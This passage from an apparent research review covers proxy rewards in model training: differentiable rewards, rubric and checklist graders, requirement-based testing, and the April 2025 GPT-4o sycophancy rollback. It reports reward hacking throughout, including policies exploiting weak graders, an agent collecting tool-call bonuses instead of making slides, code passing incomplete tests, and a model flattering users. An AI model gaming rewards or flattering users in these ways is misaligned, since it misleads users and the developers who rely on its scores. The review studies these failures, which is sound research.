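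Clark and colleagues reported that DRaFT raised a learned score for aesthetic quality more than 200 times faster than policy gradients did. But when training ran for too long, the images came to look alike, while the score stayed high.

### The same reward by both routes

A fair comparison of the two routes needs the same reward for both. *ReDiF* (Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee, 2025) makes such a comparison while training a fast image generator to imitate a slow one. The slow model took 256 steps and the fast one 8 on 64 × 64 images, and they took 50 and 5 on larger images generated from captions. The fast model started with the slow model's parameters, and its reward was the similarity between the final images the two models produced from the same noise.

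The researchers measured this similarity with frozen *encoders*, neural networks that turn an image into a shorter list of numbers describing its content. One version of the reward used only CLIP, and the other used four encoders. Both versions are differentiable, so the researchers could backpropagate the reward through the sampling steps instead of training with PPO, a policy-gradient method.

They judged the results by *FID*, which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones. Lower is better. Without training, the fast model scored 35.0 on the small images and 31.5 on the larger ones. After training, the averages and their spread over repeated runs were:

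| Images and reward | Backpropagation | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Small, one encoder | 21.7 ± 1.3 | 18.8 ± 2.0 |
| Small, four encoders | 19.8 ± 0.2 | 18.6 ± 1.6 |
| Larger, one encoder | 31.8 ± 0.2 | 27.4 ± 0.8 |
| Larger, four encoders | 29.6 ± 0.6 | 26.4 ± 0.8 |

Policy gradients had the better average in every row. With four encoders on the small images, the difference was smaller than the variation between policy-gradient runs, but it was clear on the larger images. Training on the small images took 3.4 to 3.9 hours on one processor with either method.

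This doesn't contradict DRaFT's speed-up. Tighkhorshid and colleagues compared results after a fixed amount of training, so they did not measure which method reached a given reward first. They also rewarded resemblance to another model's image rather than aesthetic quality.

The comparison has other weaknesses, some of which Tighkhorshid and colleagues point out. The backpropagation runs removed noise deterministically, while the policy-gradient runs added fresh noise at every step. The backpropagation runs also had to leave out part of the chain to fit into 80 gigabytes of memory, even with so few steps. On the larger images, they used the learning rate chosen for the policy-gradient method. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap.

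### Whether the slope leads to errors sooner

Tighkhorshid and colleagues suggest another reason to prefer policy gradients. Backpropagation follows the encoder's slope exactly, including in directions that raise the score without improving the image. A policy gradient follows that slope only on average, smoothed by the random noise in the samples, and never computes it directly. PPO also limits each update.

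The exact slope could matter because it shows how to combine many tiny changes into a large gain in score. A 64 × 64 colour image consists of 12,288 values. Suppose that an invisible change to any one of them raises or lowers the score by 0.00001, depending on the direction of the change. Moving every value in its favourable direction would raise the score by about 0.12, whereas random changes would mostly cancel and typically shift it by about 0.001. One calculation of the slope gives the favourable direction for all 12,288 values, but estimating it with a policy gradient requires averaging over many noisy samples. An invisible change can't have improved the picture much, so a gain of 0.12 would be almost entirely an error of the scorer.

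But as Tighkhorshid and colleagues acknowledge, the two methods estimate the same gradient on average when they use the same random process. The slope may therefore lead to errors sooner only because it raises the score sooner. It would be more useful for a developer to know whether one route produces worse images than the other at the same score. The table above doesn't show this, because it doesn't include the score each route reached. The backpropagated models may have exploited the encoders, or may just have been trained less effectively.

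The study's clearest examples of overoptimisation come from policy gradients. On the larger images, where training normally lasted 20 rounds of 16 prompts each, the reward typically peaked between the 12th and 17th rounds. In a run that continued to 50 rounds, the sample image stayed stable for a while and then deteriorated. By the 35th round it had visible regular artefacts, which the encoders did not penalise. The researchers therefore used FID on separate images, not the reward, to decide how long to train.

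The researchers also added a reward for images that compress to a small file. File size changes only in jumps, so they couldn't backpropagate through it and used policy gradients instead. The images moved towards large, dark areas of nearly uniform colour. They show this for only two prompts, but that is enough to show that uniform images don't require a differentiable reward.

Following an encoder's slope may even make some of its errors harder to reach. An encoder that reduces 12,288 values to 512 ignores at least 11,776 independent directions of small change. Tighkhorshid and colleagues prove this in general form and use it to explain why the reward can stay high while an image gets worse. Their proof also shows that the slope has no component in the ignored directions, so an exact step on the image would not move it in any of them, whereas random noise would. This applies less cleanly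 to real training, which changes a shared network rather than a single image, and the encoder may ignore different directions after each step.

Using several encoders leaves fewer directions in which none of them detects a change, and the four-encoder reward gave the best FID on both sets of images. A reward that compared the images pixel by pixel detected changes in every direction, and Tighkhorshid and colleagues expect it to be harder to exploit. But it improved slowly, and on the larger images it gave a worse FID than any of the encoder rewards.

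### Film reviews with a happier ending

For text, Nel's GRADE passes the slope of the score back through blends of tokens. The main version adds straight-through estimation.

Nel tested it on the language model Qwen3-4B, which had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. Each prompt was the first sentence or two of a review, and the continuation was at most 64 tokens long. The reward model was a copy of the same language model with a small classifier on top, trained on 5,000 reviews to recognise positive ones. It was right more than 90% of the time. After 250 training steps, its average scores on continuations of new reviews were:

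| Method | Test reward |
|---|---|
| GRADE with straight-through estimation | 0.763 |
| REINFORCE | 0.617 |
| GRADE with blends only | 0.590 |
| PPO | 0.510 |

The prompts were new, but the same reward model that supplied the training signal also produced these scores. Nel reports no human ratings, second classifier or measure of fluency. The results therefore show that GRADE is better at raising this classifier's score, but they can't show whether the reviews were still good text, or whether a short string of praise would have scored as well.

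The KL divergence from the original model reached about 10 to 12 with the straight-through version and stayed close to zero with REINFORCE. Nel interprets the larger distance as a benefit of stable gradients, but all the methods were supposed to maximise the reward minus 0.1 times the KL divergence. If the reported divergence is the one used in training, the penalty subtracted 1.0 to 1.2 points from the straight-through version's score, which is more than its entire reward. REINFORCE would then have done better on the shared objective, because its penalty was almost zero.

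As described earlier, the blends-only version contradicts the paper's claim that Gumbel-softmax gradients always have lower variance. The straight-through version's gradients did vary far less than REINFORCE's, although the paper calls the same figures variances in one place and standard deviations in another. Straight-through gradients can point in the wrong direction even when their variance is low, but the rising test reward suggests that they mostly pointed in the right one here, at least as measured by the classifier.

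The classifier also apparently scored blends differently from the ordinary text that the same model would write. The blends-only version's reward stayed around 0.35 during training, but it scored 0.590 on ordinary text afterwards.

It's also unclear how repeatable the ranking is. The significance tests compare rewards from the last fifth of training, so they give little evidence of how much the results would change in another run. GRADE took about two hours, compared with one for REINFORCE and one and a half for PPO. It works only when the reward model divides text into the same tokens as the policy.

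### Guiding text while the model writes it

A *diffusion language model* starts with a row of blanks and fills in several at a time, whereas most language models generate text from left to right. Before choosing each token, it computes a probability distribution for every remaining blank. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* uses the gradient of a reward model to adjust these distributions during generation.

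Its method, EntRGi, decides separately for each blank whether the reward model should see a blend or a real token. Let H be the *entropy* of the blank's distribution, which measures how uncertain the language model is, and K the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The reward model receives

(1 − w) · blend + w · sampled token, where w = H / log K

With three possible tokens and probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1%, w is 0.10. The blend is close to a real token, so it works as input to the reward model. With probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, w is 0.94, and the reward model receives almost exactly the sampled token. At values of w in between, the input is somewhat unfamiliar to the reward model, and the computed slope does not fully match the scored text.

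The researchers compared EntRGi with writing four texts and keeping the one with the highest score. EntRGi also wrote four texts and kept the best, but took three steps along the reward model's slope each time before filling in blanks. A separate 72-billion-parameter model then judged the results. On three sets of prompts, with a fairly high level of randomness in sampling, the scores were:

| Prompts | Reward, best of four | Reward, EntRGi | Outside judge, best of four | Outside judge, EntRGi |
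|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-Bench-2 | 2.99 | 3.91 | 4.15 | 4.25 |
| JudgeBench | 1.65 | 2.44 | 3.91 | 3.98 |
| RM-Bench | 5.11 | 5.70 | 4.02 | 4.04 |

The outside judge's scores also improved, but only slightly, and on RM-Bench the improvement was within the margin of error. The gains were larger with less randomness, probably because four nearly identical texts leave little to choose from.

Taking more gradient steps eventually did harm. The outside judge's scores generally improved up to three or four steps, then collapsed. On Reward-Bench-2 the reward kept rising until roughly the fifth step, which is overoptimisation in the usual sense. On the other two sets the reward also began to fall, so following the gradient no longer reliably raised even the reward model's own scores on real text. The method repeats these steps as it fills in the text, so the total number of steps is larger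 than five. Still, this is the most direct evidence here that following a text scorer's gradient can quickly become counterproductive. The experiment doesn't include a policy gradient at the same reward, so it can't show that using one would have been safer.

The researchers also trained the language model on the guided texts, making it more likely to write them without guidance. For the same number of training steps, this raised the reward by up to 0.90 more than a policy-gradient method did. They describe this as a 70% improvement, but a percentage means little for a score whose zero point is arbitrary. They measured the gain with the same reward model they used for training. Differentiating through that model takes extra time, so the new method was faster in wall-clock time in only one of four settings.

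### Using the slope only for suggestions

It may be safer to use the slope to find possible changes and then check them with the actual score. In *Cross-Entropy Games and Frost Training* (Renard, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026), a language model has to connect the beginning of a story to a later passage with exactly eight tokens. The reward is the log-probability that a frozen copy of the model gives to the new tokens and the passage after them.

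For each text the model writes, the method estimates what would happen if one token were different:

estimated score = current score + slope · (new token − old token)

The slope covers every position and every token in the vocabulary. With four texts, eight positions and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, one backward pass through the judge gives 4.8 million estimates. The method discards any token the policy gives a probability of 0.0001 or less, then computes actual scores for the most promising changes. If a change raises a text's actual score, the new version replaces the old one, and GRPO training continues as usual. The new texts are not random samples from the policy, so the GRPO gradient is biased, but none of the scores used for training are estimates.

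Before any training, suggestions based on the slope produced better texts than random changes or changes to the most probable tokens. Removing the probability threshold made the results worse, evidently because the estimates were less reliable for tokens that the model would hardly ever write there.

Renard and colleagues then trained Qwen3-14B five times with each method. They gave ordinary GRPO eight samples per prompt and Frost training four, so both used the judge equally often for scoring. Average rewards were about the same, with GRPO sometimes slightly ahead, but Frost training's best of eight outputs was better throughout. Late in training, it was better on 25 of 30 prompts.

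Ordinary GRPO often got stuck repeating the beginning of the story, which was its best output on 19 of the 30 prompts. For one story that started "I live in Astoria, Oregon," all eight outputs repeated those words, so their scores were identical and GRPO had no gradient to escape by. The model trained with Frost wrote "a small town with a lot of rain", which fits the later passage about drizzle and scores much higher. In this case, the reward model's gradient helped the model avoid a poor solution that GRPO had settled on.

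The comparison covers one artificial task, and the judge's own probability is the only measure of success. That measure is flawed, since in another story the highest-scoring text was "there lived a curious kiwi named", which does not fit the next words, "and learning new things every day!"

*Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the reward model's gradient only to decide how much credit each token of an answer deserves. A language model judges whether the answer meets a written criterion and replies "True" or "False". The method computes how the log-probability of this verdict depends on each token, then uses softmax to divide the reward among the tokens. If three tokens have contributions of 2, 1 and 0, for example, they receive 67%, 24% and 9% of the reward. The policy learns from these shares by GRPO, and no gradient passes from the judge to the policy.

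The total reward stays the same, so the gradient can't raise it directly. It can still assign credit to the wrong tokens, because each token's contribution is a linear estimate, and softmax gives a positive share even to a token that made a favourable verdict less likely.

During training, the judge was a frozen copy of the original policy, while a larger model graded the final answers. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, answers to research questions scored 68.9, compared with 65.9 for ordinary GRPO and 67.0 for a stronger baseline. With a much smaller model, the method beat the stronger baseline by 1.1 points on research questions and 3.8 on medical ones. Because the grader was not the training judge, these gains are better evidence of improvement than Nel's, though the judge and the grader both check answers against written criteria and may miss some of the same flaws.

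### Reasoning that can be differentiated

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning consists of sampled tokens, so the gradient of a loss on the final answer can't pass back through it. A model could instead reason in vectors, lists of continuous numbers passed from one step to the next. Someone argued on an online forum in 2026 that AI companies could then train on good examples alone, without a reward model. They would compare the model's final answer with a good one and backpropagate the loss through the reasoning.

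One reply was that the objective is the same by either route. Let x be the question, z the reasoning and y* the good answer. The aim in both cases is to raise the average of log p(y*|x, z) over the reasoning that the model produces. If z is made of tokens, the gradient of this average is

average of [ ∇log p(y*|x, z) + log p(y*|x, z) · ∇log π(z|x) ]

The first term is ordinary imitation of the good answer. The second is a score-function gradient, in which the log-probability of the good answer acts as the reward for the reasoning. Suppose a model reasons one way 25% of the time and then gives the good answer with probability 0.8. Otherwise it reasons another way and gives the good answer with probability 0.2. The rewards are −0.22 and −1.61, with a mean of −1.26. The gradient for the logit of the better reasoning is 0.25 × (−0.22 + 1.26), or 0.26, so the model learns to use that reasoning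 more often.

This calculation uses no learned judge, so training on good examples without a reward model doesn't depend on differentiable reasoning. Renard and colleagues describe an existing method of this kind, which rewards a chain of thought for making the next token of an ordinary text more likely.

Differentiable reasoning could still make training more efficient, since a gradient carries more information than a single number for the whole chain. It is uncertain how much it would help. Long chains of steps raise the same memory problem as image generation, and small changes can grow at each step until the gradient is too noisy to use, as in the simulated double pendulum.

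It also wouldn't show developers what to aim for. The examples become the proxy, and any mistakes in them become part of the target, as when a driving model learns from people who roll through stop signs. There may be no examples for tasks that people can judge but can't perform, such as the simulated backflip. A good summary can be worded in many ways, but this loss rewards only the wording in the example.

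The other reply was that developers can read reasoning in words, and may notice a model planning to satisfy a test without doing the task. Written reasoning can be incomplete or misleading, but developers can't read a list of several thousand numbers without tools to interpret it. Companies would get a more informative gradient but lose one of the few ways they have to see how a model reached its answer.

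## Training on many explicit criteria instead of one learned score

Nobody can read a reward model's standards from its parameters, so developers often discover its errors only after a policy has exploited them. Some developers avoid this problem by using a fixed check where one exists. For other tasks, they list the criteria an output should meet and have a language model grade the output on each one.

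### Fixed checks

A *verifiable reward* comes from a program that compares an answer with a key, runs unit tests or checks a proof. DeepSeek used such rewards to train R1 to reason. *DeepSeek-R1*, the company's January 2025 report on the model, explains that a reward assigned by a model becomes easier to exploit as training goes on, because the policy may find shortcuts. This matches the curves measured by Gao and colleagues. For R1-Zero, the first version, the reward rules covered only the correctness of the result and the format of the response. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey whose later version covers R1, the last stage of R1's training extended to general tasks and used a learned neural preference reward.

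A fixed check can still reward bad work. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct, but the same method turns 13/39 into 1/9 instead of 1/3. An answer key gives full marks for the 1/4 and so reinforces the faulty method. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that rewarding only final answers encourages models to guess and then fabricate the reasoning.

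Unit tests have similar gaps. A program that finds the median by taking the middle item of a sorted list passes every test with an odd number of items and fails on the list 1, 2, 3, 4. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua point out that a more capable model can write code with subtler errors, such as highly optimised code that passes all the supplied tests but has a bug on an untested input. Optimising against an incomplete test is enough to cause this, even if the model is not deceptive.

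Written criteria can cover some of what an answer key leaves out. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes mathematical training in which a rubric penalises spurious steps that a right-or-wrong reward would accept.

### From a constitution to checklists

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced human labels for harmful outputs with a short list of written principles, which a language model applied when it compared responses. Anthropic wanted to use AI to help supervise other AI, to make the principles readable, and to train an assistant that explains its objections instead of evading a request. Developers could also change the objective without collecting new human labels. But Anthropic trained a preference model on the comparisons, so the policy still optimised a learned score. The same principles also had to cover every request.

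*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes a method that creates a new checklist for each request. Several small models first answer the request, some well and some badly. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model then lists the ways an answer could fail, as yes-or-no questions with weights from 0 to 100. The same model scores each response on each question 25 times, and the method averages the scores. When a program can check a question exactly, such as whether the text contains a certain word, the program's result counts for half of that question's score.

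The researchers wrote checklists for 130,000 requests from real conversations with chatbots. They kept the 40% of response pairs that differed most on at least one item, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on them with direct preference optimisation. For comparison, they trained the same model on preferences from two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and from the large Qwen model without a checklist:

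| Source of preferences | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Qwen without a checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| ArmoRM | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Skywork | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Qwen with checklists | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

InFoBench and FollowBench measure how well a model meets detailed instructions, and the other two measure how often a judge prefers its answers to another model's. On a fifth benchmark, IFEval, checklists raised the score from 77.3 to 78.6, and every other method lowered it.

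The second row is the most informative comparison, because the judge and the number of scoring attempts were the same and only the checklist was missing. In one example, the judge without a checklist gave 100 points to both a correct Spanish translation and a jumble of several languages. With the checklist, it gave them 95 and 0.

The paper's title overstates its results, since Skywork did better on both general benchmarks, and on AlpacaEval by a wide margin. The reward models were also much better at ranking pairs of responses. On a safety test, Skywork chose the right response 93.0% of the time, compared with 71.4% for the checklist score, and the researchers don't recommend checklists as a substitute for safety training. Training with the checklist score sometimes worked better even though the score was less accurate, which fits Razin and colleagues' finding that accuracy alone doesn't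 make a reward model effective for training.

Even in early experiments, the policy sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself, which the criteria didn't prevent. The researchers therefore added one item with the maximum weight to every list, requiring the text to address the request directly and suit its context.

### A rubric for each question

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used lists of criteria as the reward for reinforcement learning. They collected about 20,000 medical questions and 20,000 scientific ones, and had OpenAI models write a rubric for each from a reference answer. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a man whose blood is dangerously acidic. Shortened, and with the weights the researchers gave to each category of criterion, its rubric is:

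| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Applies the formula: base deficit × body weight × 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 units over the first four hours | 1.0 |
| Explains why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first | 0.7 |
| Shows that the formula gives 780 units, then notes the lower, safer dose | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately | 0.7 |
| Mentions that the base deficit indicates severe acidosis and calls for caution | 0.3 |
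| Avoids recommending the full amount without mentioning the risks | 0.9 |

In one version of the method, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total, 5.3. This gives partial credit, which Shang and colleagues found can sometimes stall training. In the other version, which did better overall, the judge reads the rubric and rates the whole answer from 1 to 10. The experiments used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Compared with training on a 1-to-10 rating without a rubric, training with rubrics gave relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

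A smaller experiment shows where the improvement came from. Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating alone | 23.9% |
| Rating with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

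Showing the judge a good answer accounted for most of the gain. On 1,000 prompts, the weakest rubric method scored 32.0%, against 31.7% for the rating with a reference answer, which doesn't support Gunjal and colleagues' claim that the rubric method was clearly better. Removing the "pitfall" criteria, which penalise errors, made no difference to the score. The researchers suggest that a language model struggles to predict which errors matter.

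None of the baselines was a trained reward model, so the experiment can't show that rubrics are safer to optimise than a trained reward model. GPT-4o-mini graded answers both in training and on HealthBench, so the kind of answer it wrongly scored highly in training could also score highly in the test. The multiple-choice result doesn't have this weakness, but it is much smaller.

### How policies exploit the grader

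*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) later tested whether gains on a rubric are real. It came from Scale AI, where Gunjal and colleagues also worked, and the two teams shared some members. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions with either a weak or a strong grader. The weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 76% to 83% of criteria, while the strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92%.

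Every 25 training steps, they calculated the share of the policy's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%. These figures probably understate the errors, because a rejection counted only if the panel was unanimous. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong grader continued to improve.

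The most common error was to give credit for a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them. With the bicarbonate rubric, this error can rank a dangerous answer above a safer one. Suppose one answer correctly calculates 780 units from the patient's data and recommends giving them all, with no mention of risk. Another briefly recommends 150 units and explains why a larger dose would be dangerous. A strict grader gives the first answer 1.7 out of 5.3, or 0.32, and the second 2.6, or 0.49. But the first answer meets the easy half of two criteria it fails, by showing the calculation and saying that the acidosis is severe. A grader that accepts those halves as enough gives it 2.7, or 0.51.

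Graders also treated unstated claims as stated, and accepted text that was on the right topic but did not make the required point. The weak grader made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions, so a better grader seems to make the same kinds of mistakes less often.

The grader's score can't be used to detect this, since it rises until the end. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that doesn't require a panel. They had the policy write ten answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely it was to write those answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. Its size followed the panel's score closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and it was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's peak score.

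Policies can also persuade a grader to give undeserved credit. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a policy increasingly claimed that its answers met the rubric when the requested derivation was missing. By step 600, all eight answers received full credit for 41.2% of prompts, so the rubric gave no gradient for those prompts. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a grader known biases so that they can see when a policy starts to exploit each one. In real training, several biases usually act at once and are hard to separate.

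An agent can exploit one flawed part of a reward even when the other parts are sound. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam scored slide presentations on six criteria and added 0.01 to the reward for every action that succeeded. Calls to the tool that reviews the presentation always succeed. After 200 training steps the agent completed 96% of its presentations, but after 1,000 it called the review tool on all 35 turns and made no slides. Its bonuses totaled 0.35, less than the reward for a good presentation but with no risk of a failed action. The flaw was in the bonus rather than in any of the six criteria. The run also had no KL penalty, which might have slowed the collapse.

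### Rubrics that mostly ask for more

Mahmoud and colleagues then tested whether a grader's correct reading of the rubric is enough to improve answers. The three panel models compared answers from the starting model with answers from the one trained with the strong medical grader. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the starting model's on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

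The same models judged both times, so a difference in the graders' ability can't explain the reversal. The rubrics are a likely explanation. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and 8.6% penalised errors or unwanted content. After training, answers met 42.5% of the first kind, up from 27.6%, but a slightly smaller share of the second. Listing what a good answer should include is much easier than listing every way an answer can mislead, and a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion.

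This evidence is correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration once and did not rerun the training with more penalties in the rubrics. Three language models judging without a rubric are also an imperfect standard, though all three agreed on the direction.

Several remedies change the rubric or how training uses it. *Rubric Dropout* omits a random selection of criteria at each step, so the list the policy optimises keeps changing. *RubricArmor* (2026) argues that such changes to training do not fix a defective rubric, and instead tries to repair the rubric before training starts. Neither approach is guaranteed to supply a criterion that nobody has thought of.

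### Requirements as a sample of the intention

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give this problem a mathematical form in *Alignment via Generalization*. They start from *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, the theory of how many examples a learner needs before success on them carries over to new ones. Their extension, *Aligned-PAC learning*, applies the same reasoning to requirements. A *requirement* has three parts:

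- a loss ℓ, which measures one aspect of behaviour
- a distribution D of situations in which that aspect matters
- a threshold τ, the highest average loss that is acceptable

Let 𝒯 be a distribution over requirements that together represent the intention. The aim is to find a model h with the lowest chance of violating a requirement drawn at random:

P( average of ℓ(h, x) over situations x from D > τ ), for (ℓ, D, τ) drawn from 𝒯

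A rubric criterion is a small requirement of this kind whose distribution is a single prompt. Developers can keep some requirements out of training and test the model on them, as they hold back labelled examples to test a classifier's accuracy. If the model has only learned to satisfy the training requirements, it should fail many of the others.

The earlier driving example shows why each requirement needs its own distribution and threshold. Suppose one situation in 100,000 contains a hazard. The human steered around it, but the imitating model gives equal probability to steering around it and hitting it. The model's loss there is log 2, or 0.69, which adds only 0.000007 to the average. An improvement of 0.00001 on ordinary roads more than makes up for that. Under Aligned-PAC, a separate requirement could cap the chance of a collision at 0.1% on a set consisting only of hazards. A model with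 a 50% chance of a collision would then fail, however well it imitates the human on ordinary roads.

Developers still have to decide how much each part of the intention matters, because the choice of 𝒯 can reintroduce trade-offs. If hazard requirements make up 1% of the distribution and comfort requirements 20%, a model that fails every hazard requirement and no others has a violation rate of 1%. A model that fails only a tenth of the comfort requirements has a rate of 2%, so it looks worse.

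### How many requirements a test needs

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's Theorem 1 concerns the *misalignment gap*, which is how much worse a finished model does on all the requirements in 𝒯 than on those used in training. The theorem measures violations by their squares. A loss 0.2 above the threshold counts as 0.04, and a loss within the threshold counts as 0. To estimate the gap to within ε, with a chance of at most δ of being further off, a developer draws

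N = 8 · log(4/δ) / ε² fresh requirements and k = 1/ε examples for each

with both numbers rounded up. The developer then makes N random picks from the training requirements, with k fresh examples each, and subtracts the second average from the first. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, log 80 is 4.382, so N is 3,506 and k is 10. The fresh requirements take 35,060 examples and the training requirements as many again, 70,120 in all.

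The error of 0.1 has four equal parts. Each of the two averages may be off by 0.025 because of which requirements were drawn, and by another 0.025 because ten examples give only a rough estimate of a loss. Drawing more requirements reduces the first kind of error but not the second. For example, if a loss is 0 or 1 with equal chance and the threshold is 0.5, the true violation is zero. But samples of ten often average above 0.5, and samples that average below 0.5 don't cancel them out, so the measured violation averages 0.0125.

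An error of 0.1 is large because it is measured in squared units. A model that met every training requirement and missed every other one by 0.3 would have a gap of only 0.09, which is within the error the guarantee allows. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes about 350,600 fresh requirements and 70 million examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also give a more efficient method, which needs a total number of examples that grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε³, and prove that no method can improve on that rate in general.

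Their Theorem 4 gives a pass-or-fail test that needs far less data. The developer draws 60 requirements with 35 examples each and accepts the model only if it passes on every requirement. A model that misses more than 10% of requirements by more than 0.1 then has at most a 5% chance of being accepted. To detect a model that misses more than 0.1% of requirements by that margin, the developer needs 5,992 requirements.

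Both theorems apply only if developers finish the model before they draw the test requirements. If they try 20 unacceptable models, each with a 5% chance of passing its own independent test, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes.

### Training a model to meet every requirement

The chance of violating a requirement is hard to optimise directly because a pass-or-fail result has no useful slope. Each requirement's loss is often differentiable, so Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua train a series of models on weighted averages of these losses. After each round, they multiply each requirement's weight by exp(η · v), where v is its measured loss minus its threshold and η is a step size, and then rescale the weights to sum to 1. For example, if two requirements start with equal weights, η = 1, and one loss is 0.3 above its threshold while the other is 0.1 below, the weights become about 60% and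 40%.

After training, a program picks one of the trained models at random each time it needs one. Theorem 5 guarantees that this mixture meets every training requirement on average, but only under strong assumptions. Some single model must meet every requirement with room to spare, and each round of training must come close to the best possible result for its weights. With 100 requirements, a usable margin of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the proof also requires about 24,400 rounds, each training one model. That is a worst-case figure, and fewer may be enough in practice. The guarantee covers the mixture, not each model in it, so a car could still get an unsafe model for a particular trip.

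The theorem does not cover requirements outside the training set. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how many requirements a model must be trained on before it will meet new ones.

### Whether anyone can sample requirements

The tests rely on independent draws from a distribution that represents the intention. Developers can sample examples from the world by recording roads or collecting questions from users, but no comparable population of requirements exists, so someone has to write them. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could do this, but note that it may share blind spots with the model under test.

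Suppose the agent writes 60 requirements that are ten variations on each of six ideas. A model that fails a tenth of all ideas would have a 0.2% chance of passing 60 independent requirements, ignoring measurement error, but a 53% chance of passing six ideas. The requirements also aren't independent if the agent studies the model's mistakes and writes requirements that target them. This is a good way to find faults, but the formulas no longer apply.

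A biased distribution is harder to detect, because even perfectly independent draws repeat its bias. The rubric experiments nearly test this directly. Mahmoud and colleagues evaluated their policies on held-out prompts, each with its own rubric. With the strong grader, the policy also did better on these new rubrics, so its success did generalise across requirements. When the panel judged without a rubric, it still preferred the starting model. The new rubrics came from the same source as the training rubrics and also rewarded longer lists of content.

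Developers could set a harder test by holding out an entire source of requirements. HealthBench served this purpose for Mahmoud and colleagues because physicians had written its criteria separately from the training rubrics. It showed the decline under the weak grader, but under the strong grader the HealthBench score kept rising to the end of training. The physicians' criteria also put 76% of their weight on what an answer should contain.

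## Proxies in deployed systems and production training

Evidence from commercial systems rarely includes a gold reward or a second training run that differs in only one respect. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) note in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* that most known cases of reward hacking were discovered after the fact, in frontier systems where controlled study is impractical. How much can be learned about the cause of such a case depends on who had access to the training and whether anyone compared the system with one trained differently.

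### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become *sycophantic*, meaning that its responses pleased users at the expense of honesty or usefulness. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides flattering users, the responses validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

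OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, dated 2 May, describes how OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, which cover such things as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It doesn't explain what the primary signal was or how much weight each signal had.

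A made-up example shows how an extra signal can have this effect. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a poor business plan. The primary signal scores an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user feedback scores them 0.5 and 0.9. On the primary signal alone, the honest reply leads by 0.20. If feedback counts for 20% of the reward, the lead shrinks to 0.08. If it counts for 40%, the flattering reply leads by 0.04, even though the primary signal's scores haven't changed.

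The update also included changes meant to make better use of memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and fresher data. OpenAI reports that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have tipped the balance toward flattery. In the example, suppose feedback stays at 20% and a second change raises the primary signal's score for the flattering reply by 0.15. The second change alone would leave the honest reply ahead by 0.05, but with both changes the flattering reply leads by 0.04. Undoing either change would put the honest reply back in front, so neither is the sole cause.

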